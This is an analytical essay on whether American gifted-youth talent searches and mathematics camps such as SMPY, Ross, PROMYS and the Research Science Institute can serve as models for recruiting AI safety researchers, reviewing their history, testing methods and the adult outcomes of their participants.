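# Gifted-youth talent searches and mathematics camps as precedents for AI safety recruitment

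## Talent searches, mathematics camps and the argument drawn from them

Since the 1950s, several American programs have looked for teenagers with unusual mathematical ability and taught them, mostly in the summer. Some are talent searches, which invite schoolchildren who do very well on ordinary school tests to take a test made for older students. Others are residential camps, where a small number of high-school students work on mathematics or scientific research for about six weeks. One project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), has also followed the children it found into their fifties. Some people who fund or organise artificial intelligence (AI) safety work now treat these programs as a model for finding future researchers.

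Searches for gifted children are older than any of these programs. Stanley (2005), in *A quiet revolution*, traces them to two American psychologists who seem to have had little contact with each other. In the 1920s Lewis Terman of Stanford searched California for children with an IQ of at least 135 to find out whether popular beliefs about them ("early ripe, early rot") were true. Leta Hollingworth, at Teachers College in New York, looked for very bright children to teach.

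### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Julian Stanley, a specialist in test theory at Johns Hopkins University, came to the subject more or less by accident. In 1968 a computing instructor told him about a remarkable 12-year-old in a summer course. Nature (2016) identifies the boy as Joseph Bates, whom Stanley later called "student zero". Stanley had him sit the SAT, the American college entrance test, and Bates scored as well as entrants to a selective university. Local high schools would not let him take advanced courses, so he enrolled full time at Johns Hopkins at 13. By 17 he had a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science.

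A second 13-year-old soon took the same route. Stanley then sent a four-and-a-half-page proposal to the new Spencer Foundation and received $266,100 over five years. He used the money to found SMPY on 1 September 1971.

The first talent search, in March 1972, drew 450 students. According to Brody and Stanley (2005), in *Youths Who Reason Exceptionally Well Mathematically and/or Verbally*, the researchers had expected to find only a few children like Bates and to make individual arrangements for each, but they found far more. By 1979 the staff were, in Stanley's words, "nearly exhausted", and Johns Hopkins set up what is now the Center for Talented Youth to run the searches and summer courses on a larger scale. Duke, Northwestern and the University of Denver soon copied the model. In 2004 about 85,000 children entered the Johns Hopkins search alone.

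SMPY kept the research and the counselling of the very highest scorers. It moved to Iowa State University in 1986 and to Vanderbilt University in 1998, where the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow direct it. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes five cohorts with more than 5,000 members in all. SMPY identified the members of four cohorts when they were 12 to 14, between 1972 and 1997. The fifth cohort consists of 714 graduate students who in 1992 were in their first or second year at top American departments of science, mathematics or engineering. SMPY added them to test whether talent-search methods would have identified people already on their way to a scientific career. Vanderbilt University lists follow-ups at ages 18, 23, 33 and 50 for three of the four adolescent cohorts.

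### Three summer programs

The Ross Program began in 1957 at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, where the number theorist Arnold Ross headed the mathematics department and ran a summer course for schoolteachers. Daniel Shapiro, who directed the program from 2000 to 2018, writes in *History* that it started when some of the teachers insisted that teenagers could not learn abstract ideas and Ross brought several teenagers into his class to prove them wrong. Ross moved the program to Ohio State University in 1964, tried to establish it at the University of Chicago from 1975 to 1978, and restarted it at Ohio State in 1979. The program left Ohio State in 2019 and held its 2026 sessions at Otterbein University in Ohio and the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana.

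PROMYS, the Program in Mathematics for Young Scientists, is a direct descendant of the Ross Program. Glenn Stevens attended Ross as a high-school student and became a mathematician at Boston University. According to Rico Serfaty's *A Journey of Questions*, Stevens and three colleagues with the same background started their own version there in 1989. Boston University still hosts it, and PROMYS's *What We Do* lists offshoots at Oxford (since 2015), in India (2023) and in Italy (2025).

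The Research Science Institute is more a research program than a mathematics camp, though people usually mention it alongside the other two. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the American nuclear navy, and Joann DiGennaro founded its parent body, the Center for Excellence in Education, in 1983, and the institute opened in 1984. It has met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1992, and students pay nothing to attend. The center's *Celebrating 35 Years of Excellence* (2018) reports more than 1,500 applications a year for 80 places. The center now offers 100 places and plans a second site at Stanford, with 50 students, from 2027 (Center for Excellence in Education, 2026).

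These programs are not entirely independent of one another. PROMYS grew out of Ross, and Stanley is listed among the past trustees of the Center for Excellence in Education. Two of them also had a recruiting purpose of sorts from early on. The National Science Foundation supported Ross's program for more than two decades, and it began funding summer schools of this kind as part of the American response to the Soviet space program. MIT News' *Top HS Science Students Working Here This Summer* summarizes Rickover's aim as keeping the United States competitive in science and technology by nurturing its most promising students early. The idea of filling a strategically important field by starting with teenagers therefore predates AI safety. But Rickover and the National Science Foundation could count almost any scientific or technical career as a success, while a funder focused on one small field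 has a much narrower target.

### Finding, teaching and following

The term "gifted programs" covers three separate activities: finding able students, teaching them and following them through life. Each produces its own kind of evidence. Terman found children and followed them, while Hollingworth found children and taught them. SMPY did all three in the 1970s, but since 1979 it has left most of the searching and teaching to the Center for Talented Youth and programs modeled on it.

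The camps mainly select and teach students, though they also keep in touch with alumni. Shapiro mentions reports that alumni have sent in over the years, and the Center for Excellence in Education celebrates prominent graduates at its anniversaries. Neither amounts to a follow-up study, because alumni who write in or speak at reunions are unlikely to be typical, and neither source compares them with similar people who did not attend.

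Nearly all the long-run data concern people who scored well on a test, whatever schooling they had afterwards. The most admired teaching happens in camps that have no comparable data. SMPY's results about high scorers are therefore not evidence about summer camps. The later success of camp alumni is also weak evidence for testing 12-year-olds, since the camps choose older students by other means.

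### The recruitment argument

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Some of its funders want to reach people young, probably for two reasons. Research skill takes years to build, so a student who hears of the field at 16 can still choose courses, a university and a supervisor with it in mind, while someone halfway through a doctorate in another subject has to give something up to switch. And if a few people account for much of a field's progress, attracting one of them justifies a lot of searching.

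The gifted-youth programs seem to show that such searching works. Written out in full, the recruitment argument has four premises:

1. Tests in early adolescence identify people who are likely to do exceptional work.
2. Intensive programs make those people achieve more than they otherwise would.
3. Recruiters can draw such people toward a chosen field.
4. The abilities that the programs find are the ones AI safety needs, and they mature in time to matter.

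The premises are logically independent, and what a funder should do depends on which of them hold.

Even if early tests are poor guides to who will become a top researcher, because many of the best develop late or never took the test, camps might still improve the people who attend and steer some of them into AI safety. That would be a reason to teach widely, or to teach older students, and not to spend much on a search at age 12 or 13.

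If the tests work but the camps add nothing, because the students would have done just as well at home, a list of high scorers would still be valuable to a recruiter. The recruiter could write to the students, pay for their books or offer them internships later, all for much less than a residential summer costs. Lubinski and Benbow would disagree that the camps add nothing, since they think special educational opportunities "can markedly enhance the development of talent". But their claim covers many kinds of faster and harder schooling, of which a six-week camp is only one.

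The premise about drawing people toward a field can fail even if everything else goes well. Lubinski and Benbow explain career choice with the theory of work adjustment, from counselling psychology. It holds that people stay in an occupation when their abilities meet the demands of the work, so that the employer keeps them, and its rewards meet their needs and values, so that they don't leave. Mathematical talent helps people meet the demands but doesn't guarantee that the work will satisfy them. In SMPY's cohorts, more of the mathematically precocious men than women entered mathematical and scientific careers, while the women reached similarly high positions in fields such as law, medicine and administration. Lubinski and Benbow call this a contribution to society and deny that any talent was wasted. They may well be right from society's point of view, but a funder who paid to find future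 AI safety researchers has not found one if a participant becomes an eminent surgeon.

The camps' own record is little evidence that they change what students go on to do, since their students had applied to spend a summer on mathematics or science. If many of them become mathematicians, that may only be because they already liked mathematics at 16 and continued to like it. Recruiting for AI safety means attracting at least some people who would otherwise have gone into other fields.

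The last premise contains two claims, one about fit and one about time. On fit, SMPY's first search tested scientific knowledge as well as mathematical reasoning, and Stanley recalls that some participants knew a great deal of science but did not reason especially well mathematically. If a student's ability can differ that much between school science and school mathematics, a mathematics score can hardly show who will be good at choosing research problems, let alone at drafting policy.

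Even if the tests are accurate, the camps excellent and the students willing, the recruits could arrive after the important decisions about AI have been made. A child whom a search finds at 13 in 2026 will turn 27, a fairly ordinary age for finishing a doctorate, in 2040. Acceleration, which means moving a student through school material faster than age-mates, can shorten the wait. On Bates's schedule, the same child would have a master's degree in 2030. But few children follow that schedule, and those who do would not be experienced researchers at 17.

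### Four measures

Testing the premises requires four terms, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. Suppose 100,000 children take a test at age 13, a program selects the top 1,000, and 200 of the 100,000 eventually become researchers.

| | Became researchers | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected at 13 | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Not selected | 150 | 98,850 | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

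*Precision* is the share of the people selected who later achieve the outcome, which here is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. *Coverage* is the share of the people who achieve the outcome who had been selected earlier, which here is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The test in this example is good, since a selected child is 25 times as likely to become a researcher as a child picked at random. Yet 95% of the selected children do something else, and the test misses three quarters of the future researchers.

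Raising a search's precision usually lowers its coverage. Lubinski and Benbow report that 30% of the participants who scored in about the top 1 in 200 for their age went on to earn doctorates, as did 50% of those in about the top 1 in 10,000, compared with 1% of Americans generally. (They count law and medical degrees as doctorates.) The first two figures are the precision at each cutoff, and all three together give a rough estimate of coverage. A search that found every child in the top 1 in 200 would have found about 15% of all future doctorate holders, because 30% of 0.5% of the population is 0.15%, out of a total of 1%. A search that found only those in the top 1 in 10,000 would have found about 0.5% of them. The stricter cutoff raises precision by two thirds and cuts coverage by a factor of thirty.

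Suppose a camp admits 100 of the 1,000 selected children, 20 of the 100 become researchers, and 15 of the 100 would have become researchers without the camp. The *selection effect* is the part of alumni success that comes from who was admitted, here 15 of the 20. The *program effect* is the difference between what the alumni did and what the same people would have done without the program, here 5 more researchers.

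Nobody observes the 15, the number of alumni per 100 who would have become researchers without the camp, and the obvious substitutes for it are misleading. Of the 900 selected children who did not attend the camp, 30 became researchers, or 3.3%. Comparing this with the alumni's 20% suggests that the camp adds almost 17 researchers per 100 attendees, more than three times the true effect, because children who apply to a mathematics camp and get in already differ from the rest. A program as selective as the Research Science Institute, which had places for about one in twenty applicants in 2018, would have impressive alumni whatever it taught them.

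PROMYS reports that about 50% of its alumni earn doctorates, half of them PhDs in mathematics, but gives no comparison group. SMPY's top scorers, whom SMPY selected by a test alone, earned doctorates at the same rate. The two groups differ in too many ways for a close comparison, and some of SMPY's high scorers also had special schooling. But the match does show that a 50% rate is compatible with a large program effect or with none.

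A program's effect also depends on the outcome measured. In the example, the camp produced 5 additional researchers. The number of additional AI safety researchers could be zero if all 5 went into number theory, or more than 5 if the camp also drew enough of the 15 who would have done research anyway into AI safety.

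## How above-level testing finds talent at 12 or 13

School tests are bad at telling exceptional 12-year-olds apart. They have to measure a whole year group, so most of the questions are easy or of middling difficulty, and the best students get nearly all of them right. Test specialists call this a ceiling effect. Northwestern University's Center for Talent Development, which has used college entrance tests to get around it for almost 40 years, says it affects both state exams and the computer-adaptive tests that many schools now use.

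Ability varies a lot above the ceiling. Lubinski and Benbow put more than a third of the range of ability within the top 1%. This is possible because percentiles are based on the number of people, and the few people at the top are spread over a wide range of scores. On a scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1 in 100 starts at about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156 if scores follow a normal distribution. That 21-point gap is as wide as the one between the 82nd and 99th percentiles, which most teachers would soon notice.

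### Two children at the 99th percentile

Above-level testing means giving a child a test built for older students, so that very able children do not all score at the top. Suppose two 12-year-olds, Anna and Ben, take a school mathematics test with 60 questions. Anna gets 59 right and Ben gets 60. Both are at the 99th percentile, and the one-question difference could easily be due to a careless mistake. Then both take the SAT-M, the mathematics part of the SAT, which is scored from 200 to 800. Anna scores 400 and Ben scores 700.

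Anna's 400 is slightly above the average for high-school girls in the 1970s, which is impressive for a child four or five years younger who has probably not studied algebra. Ben's 700 is a good score for an applicant to a selective university. By SMPY's estimates, Anna is in about the top 1 in 100 for her age and Ben is in about the top 1 in 10,000.

The difference matters for teaching. Lubinski and Benbow report that children who score 500 before age 13 can learn a full high-school course in three weeks at a summer program, and those who score 700 can learn at least twice as much. Ben would be bored in a class paced for a 500 scorer, and Anna might well struggle in it.

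The SAT also gives separate scores for mathematics and verbal reasoning (SAT-M and SAT-V). The gap between the two abilities, known as ability tilt, does not show on tests where a child scores at the ceiling in both subjects. Lubinski and Benbow think this is why counsellors so often conclude that gifted children are equally good at everything and could do almost anything.

According to Brody (2009), Stanley chose the SAT because it had worked for Bates and the boy who followed him. Later data supported his choice of a high-school-level test. Seventh- and eighth-graders who score in the top 3% on school tests have the same distribution of SAT scores as high-school students, so the SAT distinguishes among them about as well as it does among the older students.

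Lubinski and Benbow also argue that the SAT is closer to a test of reasoning at 12, because a seventh-grader has to work out problems that a high-school junior has learned methods for solving. This argument assumes that the children have not studied the material. That was true of most SMPY participants, few of whom had taken algebra, but the argument is weaker for a child whose parents have paid for two years of algebra lessons and a preparation course.

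### From the school test to a summer course

The classic talent search had five steps:

1. A school gives its usual achievement test and looks for children at or above the 97th percentile. Barnett (2005) counts about 15,000 schools that had worked with Johns Hopkins to inform such children about its search.
2. The university invites these children, and their families decide whether to register.
3. The child sits the SAT, or the rival ACT, in seventh grade or earlier. For the most selective category the child has to do so before turning 13.
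4. The university compares the scores with a cut-off.
5. Children above the cut-off receive an offer of summer courses, and the highest scorers may also get counselling or a scholarship.

The cut-off depends on what the organisers want to offer. In the 1990s Duke asked for more than 570 on each part of the SAT, or a combined score above 1040, for its enrichment programs, while Northwestern accepted seventh-graders with an SAT-M score above 550 into intensive algebra, geometry and trigonometry courses (Education Week, 1997). Johns Hopkins used the most famous cut-off in the early 1980s, when it searched the whole country for children who had scored at least 700 on SAT-M or 630 on SAT-V before turning 13. *The Exceptionally Talented* (Stanley, 1984) describes summer scholarships for those who reached it.

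Old and new cut-offs are not directly comparable because the SAT's verbal scale changed in the mid-1990s. That change probably explains why the later Johns Hopkins criterion, reported in *The Study of Exceptional Talent* (Brody, 2005), is 700 on either part. Age also matters, since a 16-year-old who scores 700 is a strong student but not a rare one. The Davidson Institute, a nonprofit for profoundly gifted students, lists an SAT mathematics threshold of 650 for sixth-graders, 700 for seventh-graders and 800, the maximum, for tenth-graders.

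SMPY used several of these thresholds for its five cohorts:

| Cohort | Identified | Age | Criterion | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972–1974 | 12–13 | SAT-M 390 or SAT-V 370 (about the top 1 in 100) | 2,188 |
| 2 | 1976–1979 | 12 | SAT-M 500 or SAT-V 430 (about the top 1 in 200) | 778 |
| 3 | 1980–1983 | 12 | SAT-M 700 or SAT-V 630 (about the top 1 in 10,000) | 501 |
| 4 | 1992–1997 | 12–14 | Top 3% on any part of a school achievement test | 1,130 |
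| 5 | 1992 | 23–25 | First or second year of a top American graduate program in mathematics, science or engineering | 714 |

The "or" in the first three rows means that a child could enter on verbal ability alone. Lubinski and Benbow say that many participants were more verbally than mathematically talented, which makes the study's name "a bit of a misnomer". Cohort 1 is mostly from Maryland, especially the Baltimore area, Cohort 2 is from the mid-Atlantic states, Cohort 3 is national, and Cohort 4 is mostly Midwestern. Cohort 3's results describe children like Ben, so the same results shouldn't be expected of everyone who does well enough to be invited to a talent search.

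### The regional searches and their decline

By 1990 the searches had become a fairly large industry. *Interest in College Talent-Search Programs For Young Students* (Walsh, 1990) describes thousands of children, mostly aged 12 to 14, studying ancient Greek and genetics with Johns Hopkins, number theory at Duke, and robotics and fractal graphics at the University of Denver. In 2013 Duke's Talent Identification Program (Duke TIP) reached 108,000 students through its searches and also had a search in India.

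Duke permanently ended its search in 2020. Boyd (2020), in *Duke TIP to lay off 75 staff members, end Academic Talent Search*, reports that the program had served more than three million students over 40 years. A university vice president blamed the pandemic, which had forced Duke to cancel its 2020 summer session and seemed likely to do the same in 2021. Duke said it would keep some online courses and find other ways to identify students.

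In August 2021 the College Board, which runs the SAT, stopped letting children under 13 register for weekend sittings, because registration required an online account and federal rules restrict such accounts for young children. Johns Hopkins then suspended new admissions to its Study of Exceptional Talent, the program for 700 scorers, since most of its members had qualified at 12 or younger. Children under 13 now seem to be able to register if a parent submits a consent form, according to College Board's *Students Under 13*.

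The two big surviving searches now rely less on the official SAT. Johns Hopkins offers the School and College Ability Test, which measures verbal and quantitative reasoning. Students in grades 2 to 12 take it through the testing company Prometric, and there is also an online version. *CTY SAT Score Requirements*, a guide from the test-preparation company PrepScholar, lists the test as one way into the Study of Exceptional Talent, so admissions have presumably resumed. The Johns Hopkins center was still expanding its courses in 2026, when it opened a summer day program for grades 2 to 6 in Bethesda, Maryland, according to the local news site The MoCo Show.

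Northwestern dropped the old name of its talent search in 2022 but still tests children above their grade level. The Center for Talent Development's *CTD Assessment Guide for Families and Educators* (2023) describes above-level tests for grades 2 to 9 and grade-level tests for children from age 4. Some partner programs offer supervised practice versions of the SAT and ACT through the center. Western Michigan University's *CTD Assessment Partnership* lists four such sittings in early 2025, with 100 seats at each. Applicants to some Northwestern courses can submit a portfolio of work if they have no suitable scores.

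These changes mostly help families, since there are more ways in, but they make it harder to use SMPY as evidence. SMPY's long-run results concern children who reached particular scores on the SAT of the 1970s and early 1980s, usually with little preparation. Nobody has followed for 40 years a group of children selected by an online ability test or a portfolio. The newer tests may well identify similar children, but a recruiter who relies on them is assuming that they do.

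### Children whom the searches miss

The most obvious gap in what the SAT measures is spatial ability, the capacity to picture shapes and how they fit together or move. Spatial ability matters for science. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, cite decades of reviews that stress it alongside mathematical and verbal reasoning, and Lubinski and Benbow include it in their profile of a promising young scientist. But a child who is brilliant at spatial problems can be only good at mathematics and unremarkable at reading, so searches that use only mathematical and verbal scores miss about half of the top 1% in spatial ability. Searches with stricter cut-offs miss more.

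This gap is fairly easy to close, and Johns Hopkins has partly closed it with a Spatial Test Battery for grades 5 to 12. But spatial tests cannot help a child who never hears of the search. In the classic procedure, a school had to pass on the invitation and a parent had to act on it. Today's optional tests depend even more on parents.

The best evidence on removing that hurdle comes from a school district rather than a talent search. A large urban district in Florida had relied on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted program. In 2005 it began giving every second-grader a short nonverbal test, and those who did well enough got a full IQ test for free. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano (2016) compared placements before and after the change. They found that parents and teachers had failed to nominate many children who met the district's standards. Without any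 lowering of those standards, the share of children placed in the gifted program rose by about 180% among disadvantaged children, 130% among Hispanic students, and 80% among black students.

These children were seven or eight, and the IQ thresholds (130, or 116 for disadvantaged children) were well below the level of a 700 scorer, so the study can't show how many children like Ben go unnoticed. Parents may overlook fewer children that able, but SMPY's well-publicized national search seems to have enrolled around a third of the children it was looking for. About 3.6 million American children turned 12 each year in the early 1980s, so the top 1 in 10,000 came to roughly 360 a year, or about 1,400 over the four years in which SMPY assembled Cohort 3. It enrolled 501. This estimate is crude, because some children who qualified may not have joined the study, and because children could qualify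 on either part of the test, which makes the eligible pool larger than 1,400.

Finding able children may not be enough either. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Among children who had attended New York City public schools, differences in third-grade mathematics scores, at about age 8, explained less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. A later test would explain more, since poorer children fall further behind as they get older. High scorers in third grade were more likely than others to become inventors, but mainly if their parents were well off, so a search that reaches mostly well-off families will overestimate how much the score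 alone predicts.

### Whether high scores last

Some children score above any cut-off because they guessed well or the questions happened to suit them, while others have a bad day and fall just short. Because there are far more children slightly below a high cut-off than above it, the selected group contains more lucky children than unlucky ones, and its average falls when everyone takes a second test, an effect called regression to the mean. Real changes in ability add to this fall, since some children develop early and their age-mates catch up.

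The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the two tests. If a child is *z* standard deviations above average on the first test and the correlation is *r*, the best guess for the second is *r* times *z*. With a correlation of 0.6, a child at 130 on the first test should score 118 on average on the second.

*Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children* (Blanch, Escorial and Colom, 2025) made this look like a serious problem for gifted programs. Petrova (2026) brought it to a wide audience that August in *Early giftedness rarely lasts into adulthood, large developmental study finds*. The paper uses the Twins Early Development Study, which tested British twins at ages 4, 7, 12, 16 and 21. Of the 1,580 children who scored above 115 at age 7, only 16% were still in the high group at 16. The original group's average fell from 118 at age 7 to 108 at 21. Of those in the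 high group at 12, 23% stayed in it.

These figures are weaker evidence about talent searches than the headline suggests. A score of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean. About one child in six reaches it, and people wouldn't normally call that gifted. The group averaged 118, so most of the children were just above the line and a small drop was enough to put them below it. Anna, at about 135, would have to fall 20 points.

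The 23% is also lower than the study's own correlations imply. Scores at 12 and 16 correlated at 0.59, so if scores follow a normal distribution, about 45% of the children above 115 at 12 should be above it again at 16. The discrepancy could come from how the researchers counted children without a later score, or from the drop in the group's average, but either way the correlations are probably the better guide.

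The correlations rise with age, from 0.32 between ages 4 and 7 to 0.45 between 7 and 12, 0.59 between 12 and 16, and 0.65 between 16 and 21. The results for seven-year-olds therefore don't carry over to testing at 13. Blanch and colleagues conclude that identifying high ability begins to make sense at about 12, as long as someone follows up with later tests.

Other studies find more stability. Blanch and colleagues cite Scottish surveys in which scores at 11 correlated at 0.73 to 0.78 with scores after age 70. Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, combined many longitudinal studies and found that abilities are highly stable from adolescence onwards but only moderately stable in young children. They set a correlation of 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about an individual, and children's scores reach it only after age 7 and when the tests are close together. The twin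 study used different tests at different ages, which probably lowered its correlations somewhat.

Applying both a low and a high estimate to the talent-search cut-offs gives a rough idea of what to expect at 16 or later:

| Standing at 12 | Expected later standing, correlation 0.59 | Expected later standing, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | Top 8.5% | Top 4% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1.4% | Top 0.3% |

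These are averages, and individual children will end up well above or below them. They also rest on the assumption that general ability tests and the SAT behave alike. The talent searches may do a bit better than the table implies, because a child has to do well on two tests to qualify. Even so, the table supports using a strict cut-off to find people who will still be exceptional as adults. A child who barely makes the top 1% at 12 will probably be a very able adult but not an especially rare one, while a child who scores 700 will probably still be in or near the top 1%.

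A strict cut-off does not help find children who improve later. Blanch and colleagues traced the earlier scores of the 388 people who scored above 120 at age 21. Those scores had varied widely at 7 and had risen, on average, since 12, so a single test at 12 would have missed many of them. A program for 16-year-olds can find some such late developers by testing at 15 or by setting applicants hard problems, as several of the mathematics camps do.

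## What test scores at 13 predicted about adult careers

A talent-search score is useful to a recruiter only if it helps predict what the child will be doing at 35 or 50. SMPY has followed its cohorts, first with questionnaires and later also with web searches. Its members have had far more successful careers than Americans in general, and higher scorers have usually done better than lower scorers. But the advantage of the very highest scorers is less consistent than SMPY's own summaries suggest, and most members of every cohort never reached the rarest outcomes.

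### The 1970s cohorts at about 50

The longest follow-up covers 1,650 people who scored in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at about 13. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) describes their careers about four decades later. The online survey ran from January 2012 to February 2013, when the average age was 53 in Cohort 1 and 48 in Cohort 2. About 72% responded.

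About a third of the participants held doctorates, compared with just under 2% of the American population. Of the participants, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organizations. Between them they held 681 patents, had won grants worth $358 million, and had written 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books.

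A minority of the group produced these totals. About 25% of participants had published a refereed article, so those who had published averaged about 18 articles each. Only 8% had a patent, though that is eight times the national rate.

Gelman (2015), a statistician who joined Cohort 2 at age 11, reviewed the paper publicly. He was surprised to read that 15% of his group were chief executives, and wondered whether the category included people who run their own business. He also found it hard to believe that only 1% of the married men in his cohort earned more than $400,000. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell published a correction explaining that the income figures labelled as the top 1% were for the top 10%.

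Gelman also objected to reporting the percentages with decimals. With 1,650 people, the margin of error on the 4.1% figure is about one percentage point either way. Even that margin assumes the participants are a random sample of mathematically able children, which they are not.

### The top 1 in 10,000 at 33 and 38

Cohort 3 consists of children like Ben. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed up 320 of them after ten years and found that they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the normal rate. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 380 members of the cohort at an average age of 33.6, with a response rate above 80%, and compared them with 586 of the graduate students in Cohort 5, who were about 35.

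In the talent-search group, 52% had doctorates, compared with 78% of the graduate students. The talent-search members were also less likely to be university teachers, engineers or scientists (46% compared with 69%) and less likely to have patents (14.5% compared with 26.6%). But the two groups were about equally likely to have tenure-track jobs at the top 50 American universities. Of the talent-search members in those jobs, 22% were already full professors, compared with 6.5% of the graduate students.

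Lubinski and colleagues conclude that the talent-search group was at least as successful as the graduate students. They rely partly on a combined measure, which counts anyone with a medical degree, an income of at least $100,000 or a tenure-track job at a top-50 university. 43% of the talent-search group met it, compared with 30% of the graduate students. The measure is rather generous to the talent-search group, because someone who has started a doctorate in physics has usually ruled out medicine. For a recruiter who wants scientists, the better comparison is 46% of the talent-search group against 69% of the graduate students. That is still an impressive result for a group selected by one test before age 13, since the graduate students had already chosen science and got into leading departments.

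In *Who Rises to the Top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed up 320 of these people at about age 38. This time the researchers looked up employers, job titles, patents and publications on the web instead of sending a questionnaire. Of the group, 11.3% had tenure, including 7.5% who had it at a research-intensive university, and 15% had at least one patent. Fourteen people had founded companies, two were vice presidents of Fortune 500 companies, and one advised the president of the United States on national policy.

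Kell and colleagues put the share with doctorates at 44%, not 52%, although both papers use the same survey for this outcome. The difference in sample size can hardly explain the gap. The larger sample has 199 people with doctorates and the smaller one has 142, so 57 of the 60 people who are only in the larger sample would need to have a doctorate. Presumably the researchers counted degrees differently in the two papers.

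The claim that this group earned doctorates at 50 times the normal rate depends on using the higher count and a base rate of 1%. Kell and colleagues use a base rate of 2%, and 44% is 22 times that. The difference from the general population is very large either way.

### The replication at Duke

Cohort 3 could be unusual. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) provides a check by examining 259 equally high scorers from another search, Duke TIP. Duke had tested them in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center. The researchers collected the outcomes through web searches (Medical Xpress, 2016). The replication is only partly independent, because Kell, Lubinski and Benbow were among the researchers.

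The table compares Duke's group with Cohort 3, using figures from Lubinski and Benbow's *Intellectual Precocity* (2021). It also includes the 1970s cohorts where a similar figure exists.

| Outcome | U.S. population | 1970s cohorts (top 1 in 100), about 50 | Cohort 3 (top 1 in 10,000), 38 | Duke (top 1 in 10,000), 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | – | 1,650 | 320 | 259 |
| Doctorate | about 2% | 33% | 44% | 37% |
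| Doctorate from a top-10 university | – | – | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Tenure at any college or university | – | – | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | – | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Refereed publication | – | 25% | 24% | 39% |
| Patent | about 1% | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Book | under 1% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| National Science Foundation grant | – | – | 6% | 4% |

Duke's group did worse than Cohort 3 on every outcome except publications. By a rough calculation, only Cohort 3's lead in patents and Duke's lead in publications are too large to be easily due to chance. Duke's lead may partly reflect the later date of the Duke search, since more papers were online by then. The main result clearly replicated, as children who scored this high in a different search also went on to careers far outside the normal range.

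The advantage of the top 1 in 10,000 over the top 1% replicated less well. Lubinski and Benbow say that the more select group accomplishes more, and this looks right for Cohort 3. But Duke's group has almost the same rates of research tenure and patents as the 1970s cohorts, who met a far easier standard.

Age accounts for some of this. The 1970s cohorts were about ten years older when SMPY surveyed them, so they had had more time to earn patents. Age explains less about tenure, because academics who get tenure tend to get it in their thirties or early forties. The web searches may also have missed some accomplishments that people would have reported in a survey. The groups differ in too many ways for a comparison across cohorts to settle how much the highest scores add.

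### Whether more ability stops mattering

According to the threshold hypothesis, ability helps only up to some level. On this view a physicist has to be clever, but one in the top 1 in 10,000 has no advantage over one in the top 1 in 100, and persistence, originality or luck determines which of them does better. If the hypothesis were true, a recruiter would have no reason to prefer Ben to Anna.

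Some scientists have taken roughly this view. Lubinski and colleagues quote a 2005 article by Muller and co-authors that found "little evidence" that the very highest scorers have more successful careers in science. The directors of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) disagree strongly. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) covers this subject under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified".

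Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier studies found a threshold because of how the researchers had designed them. A study that could detect differences within the top 1% has to meet four conditions:

1. The test must separate people within the top 1%, as above-level tests do.
2. The sample must be large.
3. The study must look at several outcomes, and they must be rare or have no practical upper limit.
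4. Enough time must pass for people to become experts in something.

More than 90% of the 1970s cohorts earned at least a bachelor's degree, so a study that stopped at college graduation would have found little difference between the highest scorers and the rest. Doctorates and patents are less common, so they can reveal much larger differences.

When Lubinski and Benbow applied these conditions, they found no threshold. They divided more than 2,300 SMPY members, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their combined SAT-M and SAT-V scores from about age 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a refereed publication in science or literature, or an income in the top 5%. The bottom quarter also did much better than the general population, in which under 2% of people have a doctorate, about 1% have a patent and under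 1% have a publication of either kind.

Lubinski and colleagues summarize an earlier comparison based on mathematical ability alone, which followed 1,975 people from the 1970s searches to age 33. The top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured positions at top-50 universities than the bottom quarter.

This is better evidence than the comparison between Duke's group and the 1970s cohorts, because the people in the top and bottom quarters came through the same searches and the researchers measured their outcomes the same way. Lubinski and Benbow add that similar differences appear among people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality, so better degrees don't fully explain the differences.

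The threshold hypothesis looks wrong, at least for this range of scores and these outcomes. But the benefits seem to rise fairly slowly with higher scores, which matters to a recruiter. Cohort 3 had 1.3 times the doctorate rate of the 1970s cohorts and a little under twice their rates of patents and research tenure, but it came from a pool about one hundredth the size.

### Most high scorers do something else

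Even among people like Ben, few reach the rarest outcomes. By 38, 56% of Cohort 3 had no doctorate, 85% had no patent that the researchers could find, and more than 92% did not have tenure at a research-intensive university. Kell and colleagues list jobs including neurosurgeon and protein-engineering executive, but also Marine Corps gunnery sergeant and regional director of a chauffeur service. Among those who reported an income at 33, the median was $80,000.

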